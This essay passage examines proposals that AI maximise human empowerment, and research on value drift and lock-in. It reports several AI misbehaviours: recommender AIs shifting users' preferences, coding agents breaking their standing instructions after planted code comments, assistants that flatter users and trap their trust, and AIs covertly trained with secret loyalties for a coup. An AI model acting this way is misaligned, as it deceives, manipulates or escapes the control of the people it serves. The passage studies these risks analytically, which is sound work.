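Cannell then argued that the case actually supports empowerment. He is fairly confident that an ideal AI based on human values would also prevent suicide, so the two approaches lead to the same result. His ideal AI is guided by coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer.

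Cannell's main example is Bob, a happy man until a cosmic ray causes a brain tumour that makes him suicidal. Before the tumour, Bob would have wanted someone to prevent it, and Cannell thinks that wish outweighs Bob's later wish to die. He also thinks Bob would probably accept a cure, since nearly everyone who wants to die would rather end their suffering and live. He adds that most people would rather others did not kill themselves, and that greater foresight makes people more patient, which brings their values closer to empowerment.

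The tumour case is persuasive mainly because Bob would accept the cure. The person JenniferRM imagines has no tumour and has had five centuries to think. To overrule this person's wish to die, Cannell has to claim that her earlier wish to live outweighs it. By the same rule, if a woman was religious at thirty but had lost her faith by forty-five, the AI should keep donating to her church. Yet one of the main advantages claimed for empowerment is that it serves people who have changed their minds.

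Death is different because it rules out any further change of mind. This gives an AI a strong reason to wait, offer help and ask again, perhaps for years, but a much weaker reason to permanently overrule someone who keeps giving the same answer.

Cannell also imagines all the possible versions of Bob. The suicidal ones prefer futures without themselves and the others want to live, so he thinks an AI could satisfy them all by bringing about more futures with happy Bobs and fewer with suicidal ones. This means preventing an injury in the tumour case, but for JenniferRM's person it would mean steering her away from a conclusion she might reach through her own reflection, which is close to what Byrnes fears.

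Another commenter pointed out that euthanasia is legal in several countries and thought it the right choice in some situations. Other countries forbid it, so the law can't determine what an ideal AI would do. But people still disagree about euthanasia after long public argument, so Cannell can't simply assume that an AI guided by human values would always refuse. An AI would also have to distinguish Bob from someone who has made a settled decision to die. Death would take away the same options from both, so the AI would need to understand why each of them wants to die.

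## Are the values that differ from empowerment the ones most likely to change?

Cannell's other reason for leaving most of people's values out of an AI's long-term goal is that he expects the values that conflict with power to fade. He offers little data for this forecast and relies mainly on an argument about where human values came from and what would happen to them once people no longer had bodies.

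*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* starts its argument with reproduction, which evolution selects for. But people have children roughly three decades after birth, which Cannell converts into about 100 billion cycles of brain activity. He thinks no brain running on 20 watts could plan that far ahead for one particular result. Evolution therefore produced animals that pursue things useful for almost any distant goal. Cannell adopts Salge, Glackin and Polani's hypothesis that evolved organisms with no specific goal behave as if maximising their empowerment. On this view, curiosity, status-seeking and even fun are ways of gaining power. The main exceptions are sexual attraction and the love and altruism that tie people to their families and allies.

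The forecast follows from this history. Minds running on computers would not need sex to reproduce, so sexual desire would lose the function that kept it in place. They would also compete for resources, which would favour values that helped them gain power. Cannell accepts that an AI devoted to human empowerment might eventually strip away some human values, "but clearly not all or even the majority."

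How much people would lose depends on which values differ from empowerment. In the comments, Cannell describes them as nearly all related to sex, a shorter list than the one in his essay. Someone without a body might not miss sexual desire very much, but losing love and altruism would be a far greater change.

His only present-day evidence is that wealthier and more educated people already have fewer children. But people may have fewer children because contraception works, because housing is expensive or because they want to do more for each child, without valuing children any less. While people still reproduce biologically, selection also favors those who want more children. Suppose two groups start the same size, but one has twice as many surviving children per person as the other. If the children inherit their parents' wishes, that group will be 1,024 times as large as the other after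 ten generations.

### Which drives are people born with?

Byrnes agrees that many human drives tend to bring people power, but he doesn't think power is what people want. People might be born wanting power and then learn that status brings it. Or they might be born wanting status, because ancestors who wanted it gained power and left more descendants. If people are born wanting status, they want it for its own sake and will keep wanting it even where it brings no power. In the comments under his essay, Cannell mostly accepted that people are born with drives like this, since a brain can only approximate something as complicated as empowerment. But in a longer exchange with Byrnes, he said that the drive for status isn't truly innate and that children learn it very early.

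Byrnes accepts that fear of heights approximates a drive for empowerment, since a fall would leave a person with few options or none. But a frightened person isn't calculating her options, and the fear continues where it doesn't protect her. A visitor standing on the glass floor of a tower may be terrified even though she knows it will hold. Some fears don't depend on experience. Byrnes cites laboratory experiments in which baby mice ran from an approaching bird the first time they met one, and Cannell agrees that this reaction is probably mostly inborn.

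This creates a problem for Cannell's forecast. A mind on a computer can't fall or eat rotten food, so fear of heights, hunger and disgust would be as useless to it as sexual desire. These feelings served empowerment very well by keeping people alive and able to act, but if values fade when they lose their function, these should fade too. How well a value served empowerment in the past is therefore a poor guide to whether it will last.

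Raising children is the hardest case for a theory based on power. Cannell points out that children usually share their parents' interests and can help them live longer. But parents also spend years caring for children who are too ill or disabled ever to help them. Most would presumably refuse a drug that ended their attachment and so freed their time and money. Byrnes cites child-rearing as a reason to think the exceptions extend further beyond sex than Cannell says.

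The evidence about status is less clear. Cannell argues that a baby learns to control its arms and legs through a general drive to control whatever affects its surroundings. In his view, the same drive applies to the position of a limb and to a belief in a parent's mind, so the baby also learns to influence its parents. Byrnes objects that some people care much more about status than others. He is fairly sure that these differences are partly genetic and have little to do with intelligence or upbringing, which would be odd if everyone were learning a useful strategy. Cannell replies that genes could instead affect how strongly a child is driven by curiosity or control at different ages. Byrnes also admits that a part of the brain where stimulation makes a person feel high-status would be much better evidence for an inborn drive, and that he knows of none.

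They disagree about play as well. Cannell's young dog chases his cat and pins it to the floor. He thinks the cat has learned to avoid this because being pinned leaves it with few options. Byrnes replies that this explains how the cat plays but not why either animal starts a chase when it could lie on the couch. Practice may make an animal a better fighter as an adult, but a young animal can't learn by trial and error about a benefit that is years away. Byrnes also notes that rats still play after researchers remove their cerebral cortex, the outer part of the brain that does much of the learning. Cannell thinks small-brained mammals depend on the cortex much less than humans do, so the rats are weaker evidence about people.

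Cannell's best evidence is that simulated bodies can learn to walk by maximising their options. This shows that a general drive could be enough to produce walking, but not that babies rely on it. Byrnes points out that newborns make stepping movements long before they can walk, so at least part of the behaviour is present at birth.

Byrnes and Cannell disagree less than these examples suggest. Byrnes guessed that fully describing what the human brain rewards would take thousands of lines of simplified computer code, and Cannell said that sounded reasonable. Cannell also thinks that most of the complicated inborn machinery linking drives to learned concepts serves sexual attraction and altruism, in roughly equal parts.

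That last view makes it harder for Cannell to argue that the values furthest from power are the most fragile. If sexual attraction and altruism are inborn and the power-serving drives are mostly learned, the first two should be more stable for as long as people have human brains. A child raised where status brings no advantage might never learn to seek it, but would still probably fall in love. The power-serving drives would become the more stable ones only once people could edit their minds, or once competition among copied minds began to remove the inborn values.

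Even if Cannell were right about where every drive came from, it would not follow that people want only power. Steiner compares Cannell's theory to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's, which explains people's taste for music by their pleasure in finding patterns that let them compress information. Music does contain such patterns, but a machine that searched for the most rewarding ones would not end up writing music. JenniferRM similarly argues that hunger explains much of what people do, but a person left with only hunger and a lot more power would not be admirably human.

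### What the surveys measure

No study appears to have directly tested whether the values that differ most from empowerment change the most. A good test would have independent judges rate how much each value increases or reduces a person's power, and would then track the same people's values for decades. The closest evidence comes from the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries about their values since 1981.

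In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) analysed answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries to 40 questions that appeared in every round of the survey. They put the answers on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged them for each country and measured the spread of the national averages. The spread grew over time for 27 of the 40 questions. It grew most consistently for questions about whether homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion can be justified, and whether children should learn obedience. Between the first and last rounds, the spread grew by 141% for homosexuality, 94% for prostitution, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for obedience.

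The answers to the seven questions don't show whether people have come to care less about sex or about their own children. Four of the questions are about sex, marriage or reproduction, which at first looks like support for Cannell, but they concern what people should be allowed to do rather than what the respondent wants. A woman can badly want children and still think abortion is justifiable, and a celibate priest might come to accept divorce without wanting to marry.

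Most of these questions are closely related to what the political scientist Christian Welzel calls emancipative values. *Effect of emancipative values on life satisfaction across different levels of democracy* divides these into voice, autonomy, choice and equality, with abortion and sexual orientation as examples of choice. Jackson and Medvedev found that countries tended to diverge faster on questions more closely related to emancipative values (a correlation of 0.54). Since these values favour giving people more options, they could equally count as close to empowerment. The survey results therefore support Cannell if judges classify the questions by topic, but count against him if they classify them by whether the answers favour freedom.

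Euthanasia and suicide are a problem for his argument on either classification. People in Europe, Oceania and the Americas have become more accepting of all seven things (for obedience, this means more tolerance of children who don't obey). Their societies have grown much richer over the same period, yet people have become more willing to accept a choice that ends all of a person's power. One would not expect this if public values were moving towards empowerment as an end in itself, although it doesn't mean that more people want to die.

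The spread between countries is also a poor measure of change. Suppose acceptance of divorce averages 0.2 in one country and 0.4 in another, and both averages then rise by 0.4. The gap is still 0.2, so the measure shows no divergence even though both countries have changed a lot. In practice, some countries changed while others stayed the same or changed in the opposite direction. Between each country's first and last surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

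National averages can also change without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 20% of people born before 1950 accept divorce, compared with 70% of those born later. As the later generation grows from 30% to 90% of the population, national acceptance rises from 35% to 65%, even if no one ever changes their answer. The survey interviews different people each time, so its averages alone can't separate this kind of change from people changing their minds. If most social change happens because one generation replaces another, Cannell's posthumans, who might never die, could change their values much more slowly than human societies do.

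Welzel's work offers some support for the idea that values and power develop together. *Cultures and Persons* reports that he found emancipative values rising in almost every country he sampled, and fastest in knowledge economies. *Emancipating Sexuality* found that the rise continued in the 2011 to 2014 surveys. Welzel also found that growing wealth and rising emancipative values each predicted the other across 49 countries, though he estimated some missing survey results by extending trends from other years. He calls the path from wealth to emancipative values and then to democracy "human empowerment", a broader idea than the measures an AI would use.

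But greater wealth doesn't seem to change values in the same way everywhere. Income per person in both Canada and Hong Kong roughly doubled between 2000 and 2020, from about $25,000 to $50,000. On the 0-to-1 scale, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half. The share of people who thought children should learn responsibility rose from 19% to 52% in Hong Kong but fell from 53% to 47% in Canada. Responsibility is useful for nearly any long-term plan, so if Cannell's theory is right, its importance should be fairly stable. Yet Jackson and Medvedev name it as one of the fastest-changing values in Hong Kong.

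One question in two countries is too little evidence to settle this, but researchers could easily begin a proper test. They could ask judges who hadn't seen the results to rate all 40 questions by how closely they relate to power, then check whether answers to the least related ones had changed more. Even a clear result would cover only four decades among people with bodies, while Cannell's forecast is about minds that might live for thousands of years.

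### Would competition remove everything else?

Neither human psychology nor the surveys give much support to the forecast, so it depends heavily on competition among posthumans. This argument has force, because a group's values can become rare just because its resources grow more slowly, even if nobody attacks the group or changes its members' minds. Suppose two groups of digital minds begin with equal resources. One reinvests everything and grows by 5% a year. The other spends a fifth of its growth on music and friendship, so it grows by 4%. After a century, the second group would hold 28% of all resources, and if the same rates could continue for five centuries, it would hold 0.8%.

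The musicians are still about 50 times richer after the first century than they were at the start. Their smaller share harms them only if the others can outbid them for something scarce, such as energy, or take what they have. A law could protect their property, or a tax could require every group to spend a fifth of its growth on something other than further growth. With that tax, the musicians would keep half of all resources indefinitely.

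Cannell argues that an AI that increases human empowerment would be working in line with the pressure that competing posthumans will face anyway. But if that pressure would destroy something valuable, people also have a reason to resist it, just as they paint bridges to prevent rust. The AI in Cannell's proposal would be powerful enough to shape the future for centuries, so it could presumably help people agree on rules that limit competition and enforce them. Whoever enforced those rules would have great power to decide which values survived, which would risk lock-in. Even so, Cannell can't assume an AI this powerful and also treat the results of competition as fixed.

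It is also unclear whether competition would favour the kind of power Cannell wants people to have. A digital mind that copied itself whenever it had room could soon outnumber one that learned new skills and kept its options open. Reproduction is Cannell's leading example of a value that differs from empowerment, but he acknowledges that it would continue in a new form, and the desire to make copies might then become one of the strongest desires. Competition might instead remove a parent's affection for its copies, because affection takes time and may not produce more copies.

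Byrnes thinks a future that maximised power might contain little besides computers and machinery constantly building more of the same. Cannell expects much more variety. He argues that selection for reproduction, a simple objective, produced all the complexity of human values, so competition among posthumans could produce a vast and varied society. This is a reasonable argument for expecting some kind of variety. But evolution also produced tapeworms and thousands of species of beetle, so even great variety would not guarantee anything that people today would recognise as friendship.

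### What "robust" could mean

Cannell calls the values furthest from empowerment the "least robust". "Robust" could mean likely to persist, easy to specify or worth keeping, and values often have one of these qualities without the others. A feud between two families may last two centuries although everyone would be better off without it. A preference for going to bed at ten is easy to specify, but losing it would hardly matter. A parent's love for a child who can never repay it is worth keeping, although nobody knows how to describe it fully to a machine and competition might not preserve it.

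The arguments from evolution and competition are about which values will persist. Elsewhere in the essay, Cannell calls empowerment "maximally robust" for a different reason, that long-run plans supposedly converge. Neither claim implies that empowerment is easy to specify. Byrnes says he has no idea how someone could spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle as much as possible. He expects an AI to learn its concept of empowerment from everyday examples of people helping people, and that concept might be no clearer when applied to posthumans than to turtles. He would rather have people write down a formula now and train the AI on many worked examples.

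Cannell warns against misstating fragile values or locking them in, which is a concern for values that are hard to specify or likely to change. But if such a value is worth keeping, leaving it out of the AI's goal is another way to lose it, and he doesn't address that risk in his warning.

Byrnes's main objection is that these fragile values determine what kind of future people get. His examples of possible futures are a universe filled with paperclips, with a diverse posthuman society or with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Wanting more resources gives no reason to prefer one of these futures over another, because all of them require resources. Byrnes accepts that people's values may change, but he wants later values to carry on from human ones in some recognisable way. He would object if an AI deleted human values or if they were replaced at random.

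Cannell replies that posthumans will still be intelligent agents with their own varied goals, so a diverse society is the natural continuation of human culture. He adds that sex might survive because it is fun, and that things tend to flourish because they serve some larger objective. His reply implies that useful values will last, but Byrnes is asking about values that may have no use. If people love their friends partly for reasons that bring them no power, Cannell's reply doesn't show that this part of friendship will survive.

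Steiner worries that a person whose values change gradually, guided at each step by what she cares about at the time, could end up wanting power for its own sake. He compares changing values to water running downhill, which may end up in a nearby pond or a long way off. In his comparison, wanting power for its own sake is the ocean, because many rivers run into it and its water keeps no trace of where it came from.

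Cannell thinks the picture should be reversed, like a tree that keeps branching as it grows. He thinks only a narrow set of paths leads past the obstacles to a good future, and that the path generally differs for each person who starts out. That might preserve a lot of variety. But two branches could give people equal power even if people still loved their children on only one of them, and an AI that compared only power would have no reason to prefer that one.

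## How do values drift, and how could they be locked in?

Steiner and Cannell disagree about where changing values end up. To worry about either outcome, people need a way to tell bad changes in values from good ones. Value drift is change that a person did not choose and might not endorse. This definition leaves open what counts as choosing and whether her earlier or later opinion matters.

### Telling drift from moral progress

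Under the earlier-self test, a change in a person's values is drift if she would have rejected it beforehand. Under the later-self test, it is drift if she would reject it afterwards, once she had thought it over and learned how it came about. The process test depends only on what caused the change. The change may be progress if evidence and argument changed her mind, but it is drift if threats, flattery or constant repetition did.

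Only the earlier-self test counts the woman's loss of faith as drift, provided she reasoned her way to it and is still glad.

The tests conflict more sharply over Germany after 1945. A man who joined the Nazi party in 1933 might have been a convinced democrat by 1963. His younger self would have called this treason, but his older self would endorse it, even knowing how it happened. Much of the change came from pressure. His country lost a war, and foreign armies occupied it, banned his party and decided who could publish a newspaper. Even then, minds changed slowly. When the American occupation authorities surveyed Germans in the late 1940s, about half said that National Socialism had been a good idea badly carried out. The man's change counts as drift under the earlier-self test, and the process test gives a mixed result at best, yet few people today would deny that it was progress.

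The later-self test gives the right answer in this case, but it fails for a liberal of 1933 whom ten years of propaganda turned into a believer. By 1943 he endorses his new values too. He can review how he acquired them, but he will do so with the beliefs the propaganda gave him. The process test works better for him than for the democrat. None of the three tests gives a clearly right answer for both men.

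*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites two philosophers against letting a person's earlier self decide. L. A. Paul argues that some experiences, such as having a child, her best-known example, change people in ways they can't assess in advance. Richard Pettigrew proposes that people weigh the values of their past, present and expected future selves together. This is more flexible than any single test, but somebody has to choose the weights, and anyone who can influence which future self a person should expect could abuse it.

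### Cultures with too little selection

The economist Robin Hanson instead judges whole cultures by whether they can keep themselves going. In *Our Big Oops*, he argues that cultures used to stay workable because neighbours soon replaced any culture that adopted ruinous habits. Three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures. War, famine and disease tested them often, and conditions changed slowly, since the world's population took about a thousand years to double.

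Hanson thinks all of this has reversed. The world economy now doubles in less than twenty years, activists push for changes that have little to do with survival, the world's elites share a single culture, and cultures hardly ever die. He accepts that people still improve whatever they can vary individually, such as technology and business methods, but he worries about shared norms, which nobody can easily change alone. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a summary of a talk he gave in 2024, adds the premise that selection between cultures matters more than change within them, as he believes is true of species.

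Hanson's main example is the falling birth rate. He expects the world's population and economy to peak and decline, and innovation to stop. Insular religious groups such as the Amish have been doubling every twenty years. At that rate, their numbers would multiply by about 33,000 in three centuries. He predicts that such groups would then grow rich and peaceful, and start to drift themselves.

Hanson's standard can count a change as drift even if it passes all three tests. His list of plausible reversions to an older human nature includes more democracy and leisure, and less war. A society could adopt each of these after long argument and be glad it did, and he would still worry. He replies that lineages that can't sustain themselves disappear, so anyone who wants theirs to achieve something in the long run needs it to last. That is a good reason to care about survival, but it doesn't make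 survival a measure of moral progress, since a slave-owning empire can last for centuries.

People can also correct mistakes without waiting for selection to eliminate a culture, as governments did when they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But this requires people to notice the harm and care about it, and drift could change what they care about. Hanson's claim of a single world culture also fits poorly with the surveys in which countries' values grew further apart, although he is mainly describing elites. He has no attractive remedy, since splitting the world into isolated groups would slow innovation, and bringing back poverty, war and disease would be terrible.

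### How an AI can change what people want

The drift Hanson describes does not require AI. Micah Carroll and his colleagues show in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* how an AI that can influence a person's preferences could cause drift without anyone intending it.

Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, whose AI can show him conspiracy theories. Bob starts out sceptical and rates the first showing at −100, but it converts him, and he rates every later showing at +100. Suppose the AI's score in each round is Bob's rating at the time. It loses 100 points in the first round and gains 100 in each later one, so its total is positive by the third round. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective.

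Scoring everything by Bob's original opinions is a remedy that works only if he starts out sceptical. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, the AI will keep him one, and if he begins to have doubts it will try to convert him back. Retraining the AI on his latest opinions may not help, because by then he may just repeat that he likes things as they are.

Fixing the score at the start doesn't reliably prevent drift either. The paper borrows a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man who wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life. An AI that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry. When his preferences change and he wants to stop, the AI will keep encouraging him because his earlier self would have approved.

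Making the AI plan less far ahead removes some of these incentives but creates others. An AI that looks only one round ahead gains nothing from converting Bob, but it does gain from clickbait, which people click on now and resent later. An AI that plans further ahead can expect to lose from clickbait and gain from converting Bob.

Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same ratings could describe Bob's response to a statistics course that he dreads at first and later loves, rather than to conspiracy theories. In that case, most people would want the AI to persevere. An AI that has only the ratings can't distinguish the two cases. It would need information about how each change came about and whether Bob had a fair chance to resist it.

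Tomašev and colleagues review several experiments showing that existing AI systems can shift people's opinions. In one from 2023, people who wrote with the help of a language model that expressed opinions on policy moved towards those opinions. In another, from 2025, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters 64.4% of the time when it was given basic facts about its opponent. In a third, short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

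That last result is the reverse of Bob's story, and most people would call it an improvement. The experiments measure how far opinions moved, so they can't distinguish drift from learning. They are also short, and policy opinions are easier to shift than lifelong values. They make AI-driven drift plausible, but they don't show that it has happened to anyone's deeper values.

### Coding agents that abandon their instructions

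AI systems can themselves drift away from the goals people give them. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, using coding agents, which write and edit software with little supervision. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1.

Each agent worked through 12 tasks in random order under a standing instruction that favoured one value over another. In one set-up, the agent had to pass on users' records without anonymising them, because a legal agreement allowed it and later analysis needed the detail. In the opposite set-up, it had to anonymise everything. Two other pairs set convenience against security (writing passwords directly into the code, or keeping them out) and speed against security (skipping a login check, or repeating it). In some runs, comments in the code urged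 the agent to break its instruction. These ranged from a colleague's friendly tip to a notice about outside auditors. Each condition ran ten times, and a program checked the code for violations.

The agents mostly broke instructions that went against privacy or security, and mostly kept the opposite ones:

| Instruction, with comments urging the agent to break it | What happened |
|---|---|
| Don't anonymise records | GPT-5 mini went from no violations without the comments to nearly complete violation with them; Haiku 4.5 also drifted strongly |
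| Write passwords into the code | GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 broke it more often as the tasks went on |
| Skip the repeated login check | GPT-5 mini reached 100% violations by the ninth task; Haiku 4.5 and Grok rarely broke it |
| Anonymise records | GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 almost never broke it; Grok did, and told the user so |

Saebo and colleagues also had another model look only for deliberate violations. For GPT-5 mini and the login check, it found the same rise, from 0% to 100% by the ninth task. It did not confirm some other violations, including those that occurred without any comments when agents were told to write passwords into the code. Those may have been mistakes.

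"Drift" here means moving away from an instruction, and the agent's own values may not have changed. GPT-5 mini may have favoured privacy from the start and needed only a reason to act on that preference. The process test is also hard to apply. A human programmer who read a comment saying that auditors had forbidden raw records might also stop sending them, and most employers would approve. But anyone with access to the code can write such a comment, including someone who wants the agent to ignore its real instructions. The study covers three pairs of values, all related to safety, in small and somewhat artificial projects, so it is early evidence about how agents behave over months of work.

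### Goals stored without error

If values could drift forever, no mistake would be permanent. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could stop this drift. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They think people could use it to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

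Earlier attempts to lock in values failed for reasons that AI might remove. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before other countries defeated it. Regimes also change when leaders die and their successors want something else, when new technology favours new habits, or when soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd. A world government would have no foreign enemies. AI officials wouldn't age, and if they really held the government's values, they wouldn't mutiny.

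Locking in values first requires a record of them that never degrades. Written texts last, but they leave gaps. The Bible doesn't mention gene editing, for example, and nobody can ask its writers about it. An institution could instead store an entire AI mind, or perhaps a copy of a human one, and consult it about new cases. Computers can detect and repair small errors in the stored data, and keeping copies in many places would protect the record from any local disaster.

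The AI officials would also have to keep acting on those values as they learned about the world, and what they learned could change the values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest loading a fresh copy from storage for each hard decision, or asking many copies and following the majority. If each copy is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and a majority of eleven about once in two billion decisions.

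Voting among the copies is useless if the same argument or experience misleads all of them. The institution could respond by keeping its AIs away from anything that tended to change their minds. At the extreme, it could stop all philosophy, and even all technological progress. It would also need enough power to defend itself. An institution that already dominated the world could watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building weapons, founding a rival or leaving for space.

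Hostile aliens, the eventual exhaustion of usable energy, or physical events on the scale of the universe could still break such a system, according to Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman. They also admit they have no argument that rules out every source of drift, and nobody yet knows how to give an AI exactly the values its makers intend. If all minds that reflect for long enough reach similar conclusions about ethics, only institutions that banned some kinds of reflection could keep different values. The three are most confident that lock-in could last for millions of years on Earth, because complete stagnation would be enough for that.

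They argue mainly that lock-in is feasible and say much less about how likely it is. One reason they give for expecting it is that a small yearly chance adds up over time. If the chance of entering a permanent state is 0.1% each year, the chance of having entered one is 63% after a thousand years and over 99% after five thousand. This assumes the yearly chance never falls, but people who saw the danger might reduce it.

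The philosopher William MacAskill gives the best-known reason to worry about lock-in. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he asks readers to imagine that Western values of 250 years ago had been locked in. Slavery would still be accepted and women would still have few rights. People then didn't feel that their values were unfinished, and people today may be making equally serious mistakes without noticing. His argument applies even if the people who lock in their values are kind and thoughtful.

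More recent work suggests that lock-in might require fewer people to cooperate. *AGI and Lock-in* describes an institution that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up, and treats reaching agreement as a larger obstacle than the cost. *Here Are The Pathways* describes how a small group might avoid that obstacle through a coup. It draws partly on 2025 work by Tom Davidson and colleagues about AI systems with secret loyalties, which are covertly trained to serve one person or faction. The group could also use openly loyal systems, mass surveillance, or AI that its makers had successfully aligned to bad values. Inspectors could look for secret loyalties, but researchers have so far done little experimental work on any of this. A coup would only begin a lock-in, and the new rulers would still need reliable records, loyal AI officials and lasting dominance to maintain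 it.

### Lock-in without a plan

Values might also be locked in even if nobody wants that. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) counts value lock-in among the risks that can arise without any single AI behaving badly.

Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, built a model of how this could happen with personal assistants. It represents a person's values, the assistant's picture of them, and the values that would serve her best in current conditions as three points in space. Without the influence of friends and random exploration, the model has two rules for each step:

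change in her values = α × (assistant's picture − her values) + w × (best values for current conditions − her values)

change in the assistant's picture = λ × (her values − assistant's picture)

Here α is how strongly the assistant influences her, w is how quickly she learns from experience, and λ is how quickly the assistant learns about her. The assistant bases its picture of her on her past, so its influence pulls her back toward her earlier values.

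If conditions change at a steady speed v, she ends up trailing them by

(v ÷ w) × (1 + α ÷ λ)

Without an assistant, she would trail by v ÷ w. That distance doubles if the assistant influences her as fast as it learns about her, and becomes six times as large if it influences her five times as fast as it learns.

She is unlikely to notice, because the assistant shifts her values along with its own. The distance between them is only v ÷ λ, however strong its influence is. The model assumes that people rely on an assistant more the better it matches their values, whether or not those values suit the world. With the standard settings, she would use it more than 99% of the time. The researchers call this a trust trap. An assistant that flatters its user makes the trap harder to escape, because it hides any mismatch.

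The effect grows if institutions follow public opinion. If they follow it as quickly as people learn from experience, the institutions' own progress falls to half its natural speed even when assistants have no influence, to a third when α equals λ, and to a seventh when α is five times λ. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation.

They also simulated a sudden, extreme change in conditions. Users with weakly influential assistants (α = 0.1) recovered quickly, while those with strongly influential ones (α = 0.5) were still badly adapted and reliant on their assistants when the run ended 120 steps later. But the two rules above imply that these users would also have recovered fully in time if conditions had stayed the same. A person with no assistant closes half of the gap in about 14 steps, compared with about 25 for α = 0.1 and 80 for α = 0.5. The model therefore shows how an assistant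 can delay a change of values for a long time, but it does not show lock-in in MacAskill's sense.

The researchers also prove that, under steady change, stronger influence from the assistant always leaves the user worse off. This follows almost directly from their assumptions, because the assistant's picture of events is more out of date than the user's, so handing it any task lowers her score. The model leaves out any benefit from the assistant's knowledge or speed, so it can't be used to weigh the harm of lock-in against the benefits of using an assistant.

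The gradual route doesn't require personal assistants. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop between one AI and all of its users. Suppose people are trying to estimate the risk of a medicine. Each has some evidence and tells the AI what she believes and how sure she is. The AI adds up these beliefs and reports the result. Each person treats the answer as independent confirmation, although it already includes what she told the AI. In the next round, the AI counts her evidence again.

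What happens next depends on

number of users × AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI

where a trust of 1 means treating the other's belief as equal to one's own. With 100 users and a trust of 0.2 in both directions, this product is 4. The weight of old evidence then quadruples with each trip from users to AI and back, and after five trips it has grown about a thousandfold. New evidence can't keep up, so the group becomes certain of whatever the early errors suggested. With a trust of 0.05, the product is 0.25. The echo dies away and the group finds the truth. When Qiu and colleagues ran this model with a product of 0.9, all 15 runs headed for the truth. With 1.1, all 15 became confident of something false.

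The result depends on the AI adding up its users' beliefs as if they were separate witnesses. With a trust of 0.2, 100 users who agree carry as much weight as 20 witnesses whom the AI trusts fully. If the AI averaged their beliefs instead, its trust in each user would be 1/100, and the product would equal each user's trust in the AI. The loop would then be harmless as long as people trusted the AI less than their own evidence. The model also concerns questions that have a true answer. Questions of value may not have one, though a group could still stop thinking about them too soon.

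To test the loop with opinions, the researchers had a small language model play 100 people with views taken from an internet debating forum. The same model played an "expert" who knew only what those people believed. On all four topics, the group's opinions converged near one end of the scale. On one topic, the average moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9 over 200 rounds. Simple averaging would have left the group in the middle, so the language model itself probably contributed to the shift. Because one model played everyone, the experiment is weak evidence about how people would behave.

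The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues studied 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over about a year, and measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages. That variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of the older GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates on which a new version replaced an old one, as they had predicted. Among the most active users, all six of their measures fell after such updates, but only two of the falls were clearly larger than chance would explain. The researchers don't know what caused the drops and call their evidence preliminary. The variety of ideas in people's messages is also an indirect measure of what they believe, since someone may stop asking a chatbot about religion without changing her mind about it.

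### Preventing one can cause the other

Much of what protects values from drift would also help lock them in. A stored copy of an AI's original values could preserve a tyrant's wishes as well as it could protect a democratic constitution from slow corruption. A coding agent that never stopped protecting privacy would defend well against a corrupt employer, but it would also resist an honest one who had found a mistake in its training.

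Loosening the hold of old values has the opposite problem. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an assistant should reduce its influence, and update its picture of the user more quickly, when her values no longer suit her surroundings. That would help a woman who had moved to a freer country and was slowly adjusting. But the liberal of 1933 also had values that no longer suited his surroundings. In the model, he becomes better adapted as he comes to accept the regime, and an assistant that kept reminding him of his old beliefs would be holding him back. The researchers acknowledge that resisting social change can be a moral duty, but their formula has no term for it.

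Carroll and colleagues consider a much stricter rule, under which an AI may act only if every self the person might become would prefer the result to the AI doing nothing. In Bob's case, the rule allows only inaction. The AI can't convert him to conspiracy theories, but it also can't help him if he already believes them. The rule doesn't stop his friends, his news feed or AIs that don't follow it from changing his mind.

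MacAskill concludes that people may have to lock in some institutions to keep everything else open, which he calls a paradox. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman similarly suggest an institution that only a few approved processes, such as voting and moral reflection, could change. Somebody would have to define moral reflection precisely enough for machines to enforce it for a very long time. A strict definition might exclude the German democrat's change of heart because it began with an occupying army, while a loose one would count it as moral reflection when a sufficiently persuasive AI convinced people that its ideas were their own.

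## Whose empowerment should count when people's interests conflict?

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell asks who would not like more wealth, health and power. An AI could improve everyone's health at once, but it can't give everyone more power over other people. A landlord who can evict tenants at will has more options because the tenants have fewer. Rank and scarce goods work the same way. A class has only one top student, and if two families want the only empty house in a village, an AI that helps one of them outbid the other leaves the other family with fewer options.

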